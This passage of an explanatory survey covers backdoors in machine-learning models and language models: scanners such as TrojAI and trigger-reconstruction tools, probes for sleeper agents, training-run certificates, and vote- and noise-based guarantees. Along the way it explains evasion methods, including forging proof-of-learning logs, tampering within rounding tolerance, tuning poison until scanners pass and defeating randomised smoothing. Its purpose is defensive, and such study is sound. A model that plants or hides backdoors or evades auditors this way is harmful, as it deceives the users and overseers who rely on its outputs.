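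This method would not catch the broker. If the agency's data already contained the poison, its supposedly clean models would learn the same backdoor, and the suspect model would look normal beside them. Khilar's method is less exposed to this problem because it can produce its clean versions by fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

### Scanners for language models

The largest public effort to build scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and backdoor removal. Research teams built detectors, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard for them.

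*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that examining a model's weights is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew, but it required much more computation. Detectors designed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

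The programme considered large language models an unsolved problem. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the way a conversation develops, and there are far too many possible prompts to search. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. That is too strong a claim for fixed trigger phrases, as Microsoft showed less than two weeks later with a scanner designed for language models.

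*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. With suitable prompts and settings, a model will often reproduce a whole example, including the trigger and the response. The scanner collects many such outputs, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. If the scanner succeeds, it supplies the triggered examples that Kaneko's auditor needs.

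According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Matsuoka warns that the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore anything that only resembles the trigger. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service. It also does not repair models, so the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it.

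An outside test suggests why triggers without a fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. When the researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set it off. This shows that unprompted sampling is a weak signal for such triggers. It does not measure how often Microsoft's complete scanner would miss them, because the researchers sampled at a single setting and the scanner tries 510.

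Auditors can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. Matsuoka describes experiments in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The probe scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built it from generic examples that did not contain the trigger. The result comes from controlled models, and an attacker who trained against a known probe might hide the signal.

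### How much a clean scan is worth

A published detection rate describes the backdoors that researchers chose to test. Suppose 1% of the image classifiers on a public hub contain a backdoor of the kinds that Yu and colleagues tested. If their scanner clears a model, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to about 0.01%. But if the attackers froze the head, and the scanner detects only 5% of the attackers' models, the chance falls only to 0.97%. The user sees the same clean result in both cases, so they can't tell which figure applies.

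Even a scanner's false-alarm rate can change from one set of models to another. When Yu and colleagues tested a recent scanner called BARBIE on their own collection, it found 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. They suspect BARBIE could not handle the ordinary variation between clean models trained from different random starting points.

Attackers can also run public scanners themselves. Even if scanners catch 99% of a trainer's backdoored models, the trainer could make several hundred and release one that passes, if the models are small enough to train cheaply. The broker can likewise train models on the poisoned records and adjust the poison until the scanners find nothing. But the broker does not choose the bank's architecture, training settings or random numbers, so scanners may still detect a backdoor in the bank's model that they missed in the broker's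 own models.

A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, so it does not certify that the model has no backdoor. The undetectability proofs do not apply to a backdoor installed only through labels, but an auditor would need triggered examples to reconstruct the backdoor's rule, and no scanner is guaranteed to supply them.

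## Checking the training run instead of the finished model

No scan can clear the bank's loan classifier of every possible backdoor, so the bank might ask the company to prove how it made the classifier. A process certificate is evidence that a model was produced by running a stated training procedure on stated data. With a sound certificate, the bank would know that nobody edited the weights by hand or secretly added training examples, without having to know what a backdoor looks like.

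### What the certificate has to cover

The certificate must identify the training data, the code and the random numbers, and prove that the company's machines used exactly these to produce the finished weights. The company can commit to the data by publishing a hash of it before training starts. The code includes settings such as the step size and the versions of the software libraries. Random numbers set the starting weights, shuffle the examples into batches and, in some methods, switch off neurons during training.

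In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that trainers record all of this, along with the type of chip, and sign a statement that ties the record to the finished model's hash. A signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true, and it is hard to prove that the computation ran as stated. Tan and colleagues also accept that subtle backdoors could get past such checks.

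### Rerunning parts of a logged run

The bank could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs the settings, hashes of the data and which examples went into each batch. An auditor loads one saved checkpoint, runs the next k steps and accepts that stretch if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

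The method was meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of remote machines that share a training job. It was aimed at cheats who wanted to avoid the cost of training, but a company that plants a backdoor may be willing to pay for a full run.

Saving checkpoints takes a lot of storage. According to *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), saving 25 million weights after each of a million steps would take about 100 terabytes. Saving them every 2,000 steps would take about 50 gigabytes, but the auditor would then have to rerun at least 2,000 steps for each comparison.

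If an auditor checks each step with probability c, the chance of catching a trainer who tampers with t steps is

1 − (1 − c)^t.

An auditor who checks 1% of the training steps has about a 92% chance of detecting an attack that alters 250 steps. The chance falls to about 10% if the attack alters 10 steps, and to 1% if it alters only one. To catch the 10-step attack 92% of the time, the auditor would have to check about 22% of the run.

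In pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. A trainer who secretly added each document at a different step would have to falsify 250 steps and would probably get caught. Packing the documents into fewer steps would lower that risk, although Souly and colleagues found that concentrated poison works less well. A trainer who edits the weights directly would have to falsify only one step.

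The arithmetic assumes the trainer can't predict which steps the auditor will check. The auditor must therefore choose them after the trainer has committed to the log, for example by publishing a hash of it. The trainer must also have only one attempt. Someone who tampered with 250 steps and could start again after each failure would pass the audit after about 12 tries on average.

### Why honest reruns disagree

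Honest reruns rarely match exactly, because the order of additions varies and computers round each result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each long sum among many arithmetic units, and different models of GPU split it differently.

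Engineers can prevent this by forcing all machines to add in the same order or by logging how each number was rounded. Su and colleagues estimate that one such logging method would add 4.75 times as much computation as their own approach and need more than 1,000 times as much storage.

Auditors usually accept small differences instead. If W is the logged checkpoint and W′ is the result of the rerun, the stretch passes when

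‖W′ − W‖ < δ,

where the bars mean the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. To avoid rejecting honest trainers, δ must be larger than the differences that rounding causes. A dishonest trainer can then make any change that stays within it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the test reduces millions of weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints could pass.

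### How proof-of-learning was broken

The first published attack on proof-of-learning, by Zhang and colleagues, exploited this tolerance. The attacker has a finished model but no genuine log. They draw a straight line from some starting weights to the finished ones and list points along it as checkpoints, each closer to the next than δ. Then they alter the logged training data until training on it barely moves the weights. An auditor who reruns the training from any checkpoint ends up almost at the same weights, which are close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. A company that had edited the bank's model by hand could forge a log this way.

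Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) object in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only if the auditor allows a large tolerance. In one of Zhang's tests, the weights could differ by 10% after 100 steps, and an auditor can prevent that by comparing checkpoints more often. But they then found attacks that need less computation and work across different auditor settings.

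Fang and colleagues also found a weakness in how the original method chose which steps to check. To save effort, the auditor checked the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that forged logs contain big jumps. A cheat who knows this rule can steer the auditor towards steps that will pass. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without understanding much better how training behaves.

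### Measuring the room for cheating

Su and colleagues measured how much a trainer can do within the tolerance. In their test, a dishonest trainer fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and added a small push to each update, as strong as the auditor's check allowed. The pushes were meant to change 100 correct predictions on which the model was nearly undecided.

The trainer changed none of the predictions when the auditor compared weights after every step, 13% when the auditor compared them every 100 steps, and all of them when the auditor compared them every 2,000 steps. For the image network ResNet-152, the trainer changed 60% even with a comparison after every step. The tested predictions were the easiest to change, so the test does not show that a trainer could install a full backdoor this way.

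Su and colleagues' own method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. Before the real run, honest reruns on different GPUs establish the normal range of gradient differences. The auditor rejects a stretch if its differences exceed three times that range. In the same test, the trainer changed no predictions, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. The method also caught cruder cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch, in every stretch that the auditors reran.

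With five auditors each rerunning 5% of the run, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. But a trainer who tampers within a single stretch then has only a 5% chance of being checked. Su and colleagues make up for this by having the trainer pay a deposit, which it loses if caught. By their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer, the deposit must be about 21 times what the trainer would gain from cheating, less the trainer's fee. A trainer may be able to afford that if cheating would only save it computing costs. But if the loan company expected to earn a million dollars from its profile-cleaning service, it would have to deposit about 21 million.

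### Comparing independent trainers

A bank without the machines to rerun any of the training can pay other companies to do it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) describe a client who gives one main company the data, code, settings and starting weights. The company trains in stretches of, for example, 2,000 steps. For some stretches, the client sends the same job to several other companies, starting from the main company's latest weights.

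The client then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves on the same inputs. Models from honest companies should differ only by chance, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. If the distances between the main company's model and the others fall outside this cluster, the client rejects the main company's work.

The researchers simulated 16 companies, eight honest and eight planting different backdoors, and identified 99.6% of the dishonest ones. Most of the tests used small image networks, though they also tried the larger VGG-19 and some language tasks. They argue that scanning the finished model is a poor substitute, because a trainer can weaken the signs a scanner looks for. When the trainer cut the learning rate on poisoned examples to a hundredth of normal, the scanner Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models.

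In one of their examples, training takes 45 stretches. If the client has two extra companies each repeat the same nine, it has at most a 20% chance of discovering tampering within a single stretch. This adds 40% to the cost of training, plus the cost of comparing the models. A backdoor planted in an unchecked stretch can carry over into later ones, because the other companies start from the main company's weights. Further training might erase the backdoor, but the main company can reinforce it.

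The method assumes that enough of the companies are honest and that the dishonest ones neither collude nor plant the same backdoor. Otherwise, the dishonest companies' models could form their own cluster. Su and colleagues also found that the method tolerates a wide range of small changes. When one of seven companies cheated, the same kind of push changed 64% of the targeted predictions without detection. In earlier tests by Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, several attackers who knew the method could not evade it, but they were trying to plant ordinary backdoors.

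### Checking each step as it happens

An auditor who waits until training ends may find that months of computation are worthless. In *Pots* (proof-of-training-steps), Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) have the auditor check each step before the trainer continues. The trainer sends the new weights, along with the batch of examples and the settings used. The auditor starts from the previous weights, retrains only the last layer or last few layers on that batch, and compares the result with the trainer's version of those layers.

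This works for a single step because the update to the last layers depends only on the weights before the step, so freezing the earlier layers doesn't change the result. Over several steps, freezing them does change the result, because the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not. In the tests, detection got worse as the number of steps between checks rose from one to four.

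The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For most of them, checking only the last layer revealed the deception when about 10% of a batch was poisoned. For one Llama model, that check worked only when 50% was poisoned, and detecting less required checking more layers. When the trainer secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps, the difference was much larger and easy to detect. A check took as little as a third as long as a training step.

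A pretraining batch can contain thousands of examples, so one poisoned document would make up a much smaller share of the batch than the researchers tested. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The auditor never compares the frozen layers, so a trainer who edited only those would pass unless the auditor sometimes reran the whole step.

### A fingerprint of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines a record of every step with occasional reruns. The verifier has the starting weights, and a checking program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines. At each step, the checking program records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model before and after the update. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or alter a record without breaking the chain.

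The program records each step before deciding, unpredictably, whether to rerun it. It reruns about 1% of steps on the same hardware, where it can repeat the calculation closely. The fingerprints stop the trainer from swapping in different weights between steps, since the model at the end of one step must match the model at the start of the next. To make a fingerprint, the program multiplies the weights by fixed random vectors and hashes the results. Changing only a few weights almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A trainer could design a change spread over many weights that keeps the fingerprint the same, but the reruns can catch that kind of change more easily.

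The system worked on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main tests, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. When Liu and Sharma secretly added, removed or replaced enough training text for poisoning to have worked in earlier studies, the system caught the change almost every time. However, they spread the altered text evenly through the run. A trainer who confined it to ten steps would have about a 90% chance of escaping the reruns, according to the spot-check formula.

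The records can also show whether a particular passage was part of the training data. If someone discovered poisoned documents in a popular dataset, users could check which certified models were trained on them. Nobody could do this for the models trained on LAION-5B.

The weakest point is the checking program, because the trainer controls the machine it runs on. The formal proof assumes that cryptography guarantees the program's output can be trusted. The fast version instead relies on scrambled code that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a company that stood to gain from a backdoor would have good reason to attack the code.

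### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that every calculation in a training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. It does not rely on sampling steps or allowing a tolerance for rounding.

The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them. It then expresses the whole training step as equations between polynomials, using whole numbers modulo a very large prime. The proof tests these equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d of the roughly 2^254 possible points. A single wrong number anywhere in the calculation therefore makes the polynomials differ almost everywhere, and a random test is almost certain to expose it. An auditor who only spot-checks training steps can miss a false step, because the other steps still look correct.

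The trainer uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine, so rounding does not cause disagreements. The proof therefore applies only to a model trained with that arithmetic, which is not how models are usually trained.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning. Liu and Sharma report that it takes under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to fine-tuning language models with 3 to 13 billion weights using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. Proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a powerful GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

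*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving the step took about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the slowest model, proving 10,000 such steps one after another would take about 29 days, not counting the commitments. Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many of these proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step required 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the program had to handle one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

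Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that takes less computation but shows only that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The amount of computation does not depend on the length of training. However, the bank gets little more than a trustworthy test result, and ordinary tests miss backdoors.

### Secure hardware

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is supposed to keep even the machine's owner from interfering with a program inside it. The trainer loads the agreed code and data into this area. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key installed by the manufacturer, so the bank can confirm which program ran. The program can also have the chip sign hashes of the data and the finished weights.

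Xia and colleagues describe the secure-hardware approach as fast, but they measured only zero-knowledge proofs. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues had grouped it with methods that required too much computation for deep learning. The bank has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the design of its protected area, and Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI programs running in such hardware. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that secure hardware alone can't show which data the trainer used or whether each update was correct, and recommend combining it with cryptographic proofs.

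| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | 4 billion weights, in tests by Su and colleagues | Reruns of chosen stretches and storage for checkpoints | Forged logs can pass |
| OVIG | 4 billion weights | 14.3% more computation with 5% of the run checked | Misses tampering in unchecked stretches |
| Independent trainers | 4 billion weights, in tests by Su and colleagues | Each checked stretch repeated by every extra company | Companies may collude |
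| Proof-of-training-steps | 1.5 billion weights | About a third of a step's time or more per check | Does not compare the frozen layers |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Relies on a program on the trainer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training step | Too slow for long runs |

Most of these methods are for fine-tuning or have been tested mainly on it. A fine-tuning certificate takes the downloaded checkpoint as given, so a backdoor already in that checkpoint would not affect the result. To cover a model's whole history, the user needs certificates that go back to its random starting weights. Training Witnesses covers pretraining, but only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

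### Poisoned data can still pass

Suppose a certificate proves that the company trained the bank's model correctly on the broker's records. The model still approves bad loans with amounts ending in 13, because honest training on those records produces that rule. The certificate shows that the company did not tamper with the training, but it does not show that the model is safe.

Certifying the training run makes the auditor's task easier. If the certificate rules out tampering with the weights, the code and the random numbers, any planted backdoor must have come in through the data. Kaneko's result then applies, provided the attacker did not use the secret rule to optimise the poisoned inputs. An auditor with enough labelled examples could reconstruct the trigger rule. The auditor also knows which dataset to search and who supplied it.

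A zero-knowledge proof lets the company keep the training data private, but then the bank can't search the data itself. It would learn only that the model came from some fixed dataset. The bank would need an independent auditor with permission to see the data and confirm that they match the commitment.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A trainer who tampers only with the random numbers, as in the random-features backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, can pass all of these checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a verifier who first checks that the starting weights look random, but the altered numbers in that backdoor would also pass this test.

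The simplest remedy is for the user to supply the random numbers. In OVIG, the model's owner publishes the random seeds and the order of the data before training begins. A seed is a short number from which a standard program generates the random numbers. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues let the client choose the starting weights. They also note that a trainer can use clean data to plant a backdoor in the model by changing the order of the examples, so the user's seed should determine the order too.

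This protects the bank from the company, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the bank. If the bank later sells the model, the buyer has to trust the bank's choice of seed. The bank and the company can avoid this problem by generating the seed together:

1. The company picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The bank announces a number of its own.
3. The company reveals its number, and the bank checks it against the commitment.
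4. They add the two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by an agreed number.

With numbers from 0 to 99, for example, 37 and 85 add up to 122, and the last two digits give a seed of 22. A real seed would be far longer. If either side picks its number at random, the result is random, because neither could adjust its choice to the other's. The company might refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result, so the bank must treat a refusal as a failed certificate and not start again. A buyer who suspects the company and the bank colluded would want the seed to come from a public source of randomness that neither controls.

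The company must also commit to the data and the code before anyone knows the seed, or it could design them to suit the seed. Even then, any tolerance for rounding leaves the company some control, because at each step it could choose the most useful of the many results that an auditor would accept. This is a further reason to keep the tolerance small.

### When the trainer writes the recipe

The bank may have hired the company because nobody at the bank knows how to train a model. In that case, the company chooses the architecture, the settings, the data-cleaning method and the error to minimize. A certificate would show that the company followed its own procedure, but the procedure could contain the backdoor, for instance in a data-cleaning program that relabels a few records or in an architecture with a built-in trigger detector.

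Some certificates don't require the user to see the training procedure. In Training Witnesses, the verifier can confirm that the trainer used the same update program throughout without learning what that program does. The system limits the program's size, which makes it harder to hide much information in it, but a rule about two digits takes very little space. Zero-knowledge proofs usually don't hide the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the procedure is part of the public method for checking the proof. Companies often treat it as a trade secret and may refuse to publish it.

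A published recipe is easier to examine than billions of weights, since people wrote it to be read. The bank could pay an independent expert to review the recipe, or require a standard one many others have already studied. The reviewer would still have to decide how much to trust the software libraries the recipe calls, which can contain millions of lines of code. Unusual choices would be the hardest to judge, because the company could plausibly defend each as part of the expertise the bank is paying for.

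## Guarantees that do not depend on finding the backdoor

A bank that trains its own classifier doesn't have to worry about a dishonest trainer, but the broker's data may still include poisoned records that no scan detects. The bank can protect itself with a prediction certificate, which proves that the classifier's answer to one application would be the same whatever changes an attacker had made to the training data, up to a set limit. The bank doesn't need to find the poisoned records or know whether there are any.

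A bank that received its model from someone else needs mitigation, which means changing or wrapping the model so that any backdoor loses its effect, whether or not anyone has found it. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes does this, but without any proof that it worked. A few other methods have proofs that hold under strict conditions.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. An added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote.

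Suppose 1,000 models vote on a loan application, and 620 refuse it while 380 approve it. Each poisoned record can turn at most one refusal into an approval. Adding 119 poisoned records therefore cannot change the decision, because the vote would still be at least 501 to 499 for refusal. Adding 120 could produce a tie.

In general, if the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the certificate covers

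(n₁ − n₂)/2

added or removed records, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the bank first subtracts one from the gap. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another. A certificate for 119 added records therefore covers only 59 altered ones.

If the bank dealt the records out in order, the broker could insert one record at the top and shift all the others into different parts, which would affect every model. Levine and Feizi avoid this by assigning each example to a part based only on its content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed, because the proof requires that the same examples always produce the same model.

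The bank can issue a certificate without clean data. It counts the votes of models trained on the records it has, and if the margin is wide enough, the proof shows that models trained without the poison would have given the same answer. This applies to each application as it arrives, including any trigger. If the models approve a request for 20,013 by such a margin, models trained on clean records would have approved it too.

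A certified answer may still be wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the defence assumes the trigger does not work on models trained without poison, so a natural backdoor or an adversarial example could get through with a valid certificate. The bank must also count the votes for each new application, because a wide margin on ordinary applications doesn't guarantee a wide margin on one with a trigger.

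### How much poison the certificates cover

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of added or removed training images for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
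|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Digits are so easy to learn that a model trained on only 20 of them gets about half right, and 3,000 such models together get 93% right. Photographs are harder to learn. With the training set split into 50 parts, each model trains on 1,000 photographs, and the certificate covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the set. Using more parts weakened the certificate because the models became less accurate and their predictions differed more.

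The certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are models. Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 documents, so a developer would need at least 500 models to certify an answer against that many poisoned documents. Splitting the largest corpus in that study, 260 billion tokens, among 500 models would give each about half a billion tokens, less than a tenth of the study's smallest corpus.

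There may be no method much better than partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, the method comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that its models need as few examples as possible to learn.

Certificates are stronger against an attacker who can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the inputs without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, and the vote was 89.0% accurate. But the broker in the loan case writes whole records, so the bank couldn't rely on these stronger certificates.

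*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) further strengthened the certificates for changed labels. The standard proof assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote, although most models would take more than one. The researchers calculate how many changed labels it would take to move each model to each possible answer, then find the smallest total that would change the result of the vote.

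Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, and a tie would leave the answer unchanged. An attacker has to flip three votes. The standard certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a vote, so it covers two changed labels. If flipping any one vote takes at least 50 changed labels, the new certificate covers 149. On CIFAR-10, the new method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, whose training is easier to describe mathematically. Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use looser bounds for networks of ordinary size.

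Researchers have also extended the method to data that do not divide neatly into separate examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs, in which links connect items, by assigning each link or label to exactly one part. This version would suit a bank that also uses records of transfers between customers.

### What the vote costs

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each example is used to train only one of them. Wang and Feizi tested this on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made the networks narrower as they split the data into more parts, since a model that learns from less data can be smaller. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model trained on all the data.

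Most of the extra computation happens during classification, because every model has to process every input. Classifying 50,000 images took 77.9 seconds with the 16 models and 13.6 seconds with the single one. The guarantee at this scale is also small, covering at most eight added images out of 1.28 million even if all 16 models agree.

### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token influences the ones after it, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second. There are also too many possible answers to count votes for each separately. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method to this setting.

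A guarantee can cover stability or validity. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token in a stretch of text. Validity means only that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Validity is often what the user cares about, and it can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with nine votes for "You", nine for "Please" and two for a harmful word. An attacker who flips one vote can decide which harmless word wins. To make the harmful word win outright, the attacker must flip at least six votes, since five would at best produce a tie.

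In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained an agent to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-weight language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to make the agent call a different tool. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. But the agent chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, so many of the certified answers may have been wrong.

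Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, cut the time per request to about a sixth. The median certificate then covered 163 examples, and accuracy fell to 54%.

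Longer text is harder to protect. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences about chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The basic method guaranteed the stability of about six tokens on average against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. A refined voting scheme raised the guarantee against one poisoned example to about eight tokens. The validity guarantees were longer, at 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 to 9 against nine.

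Voting can also help where no certificate applies. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models insert a chosen name, such as Tesla, into their answers. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% when 20 models voted. With 10% of the data poisoned, every part could contain poisoned examples, so an attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

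All of these certificates depend on honest training. If the loan company trained the 1,000 models for the bank, it could put the same backdoor in all of them and win every vote. A process certificate for each model could rule that out. A shared starting point is also a risk. All 500 agents in the tool test began as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could survive in every copy, and splitting the fine-tuning data would not prevent that.

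### Averaging over noisy copies

Another method, randomised smoothing, protects a model that is already trained. The user adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples.

It works because the noisy copies of an input and of a slightly altered version are hard to tell apart, so the model gives almost the same mix of answers to both. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the more common answer to a share p of the copies. No change to the input shorter than

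σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If 95% of the copies get the same answer, the guarantee covers any change shorter than about 1.64σ. In practice, the user has to estimate p from a limited number of copies.

Random noise would defeat the simplest backdoor in the loan classifier. If the bank made many copies of a request for 20,013 and randomly shifted the amount in each by a few hundred, hardly any would still end in 13, so most would get the answer the classifier would give without the backdoor.

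But the formula guarantees only that similar inputs get the same answer, and that answer could be the one the attacker wants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs near the given one. A trainer who knows the noise level can make the model wrong throughout a region much wider than the noise.

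For example, the company could make the classifier approve every request for between 58,000 and 62,000 from applicants who earn between 6,000 and 8,000 a year. If the bank adds noise of about 200 to each number, nearly all noisy copies of an application from the middle of this region stay inside it, so smoothing confirms the bad approval. Few real applicants earn so little and ask for so much, so the region would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy in tests.

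A trainer can also build such a region around a particular person, who then doesn't have to change anything in the application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company that keeps a secret list of favoured taxpayers. They also cite research in which attackers defeated smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data, so the broker might be able to defeat it too.

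Noise-based guarantees work at a realistic scale for honestly trained models. Levine and Feizi describe a related method that hides random pixels instead of adding noise. It certified the median ImageNet image against changes to any 16 pixels.

Adding noise to the training data instead would protect against poisoning, but the guarantees have covered only tiny changes. In one study that Levine and Feizi discuss, the largest guarantee covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across a training set of 13,007 images of digits.

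### Flagging a trigger at run time

Some backdoors are undetectable to an auditor who has only the model. The auditor's task may be easier with a suspicious input in hand, because the question is then whether the model's answer to that input is genuine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

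1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest model from an agreed class and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give the wrong answer to the trigger, but may differ from the honest model on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

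The defender receives the model's full description and can run the model on as many random inputs as it likes. The defender's confidence is the probability that it wins the game.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender might have no way to tell a backdoored model from an honest one. Suppose every model in the class approves exactly one loan application and refuses all the others. The attacker could choose an honest model that approves only the trigger and a backdoored model that approves only some other application. The defender would then receive a backdoored model and a trigger that it refuses. An honest model paired with a random application would look the same, so the defender could only guess.

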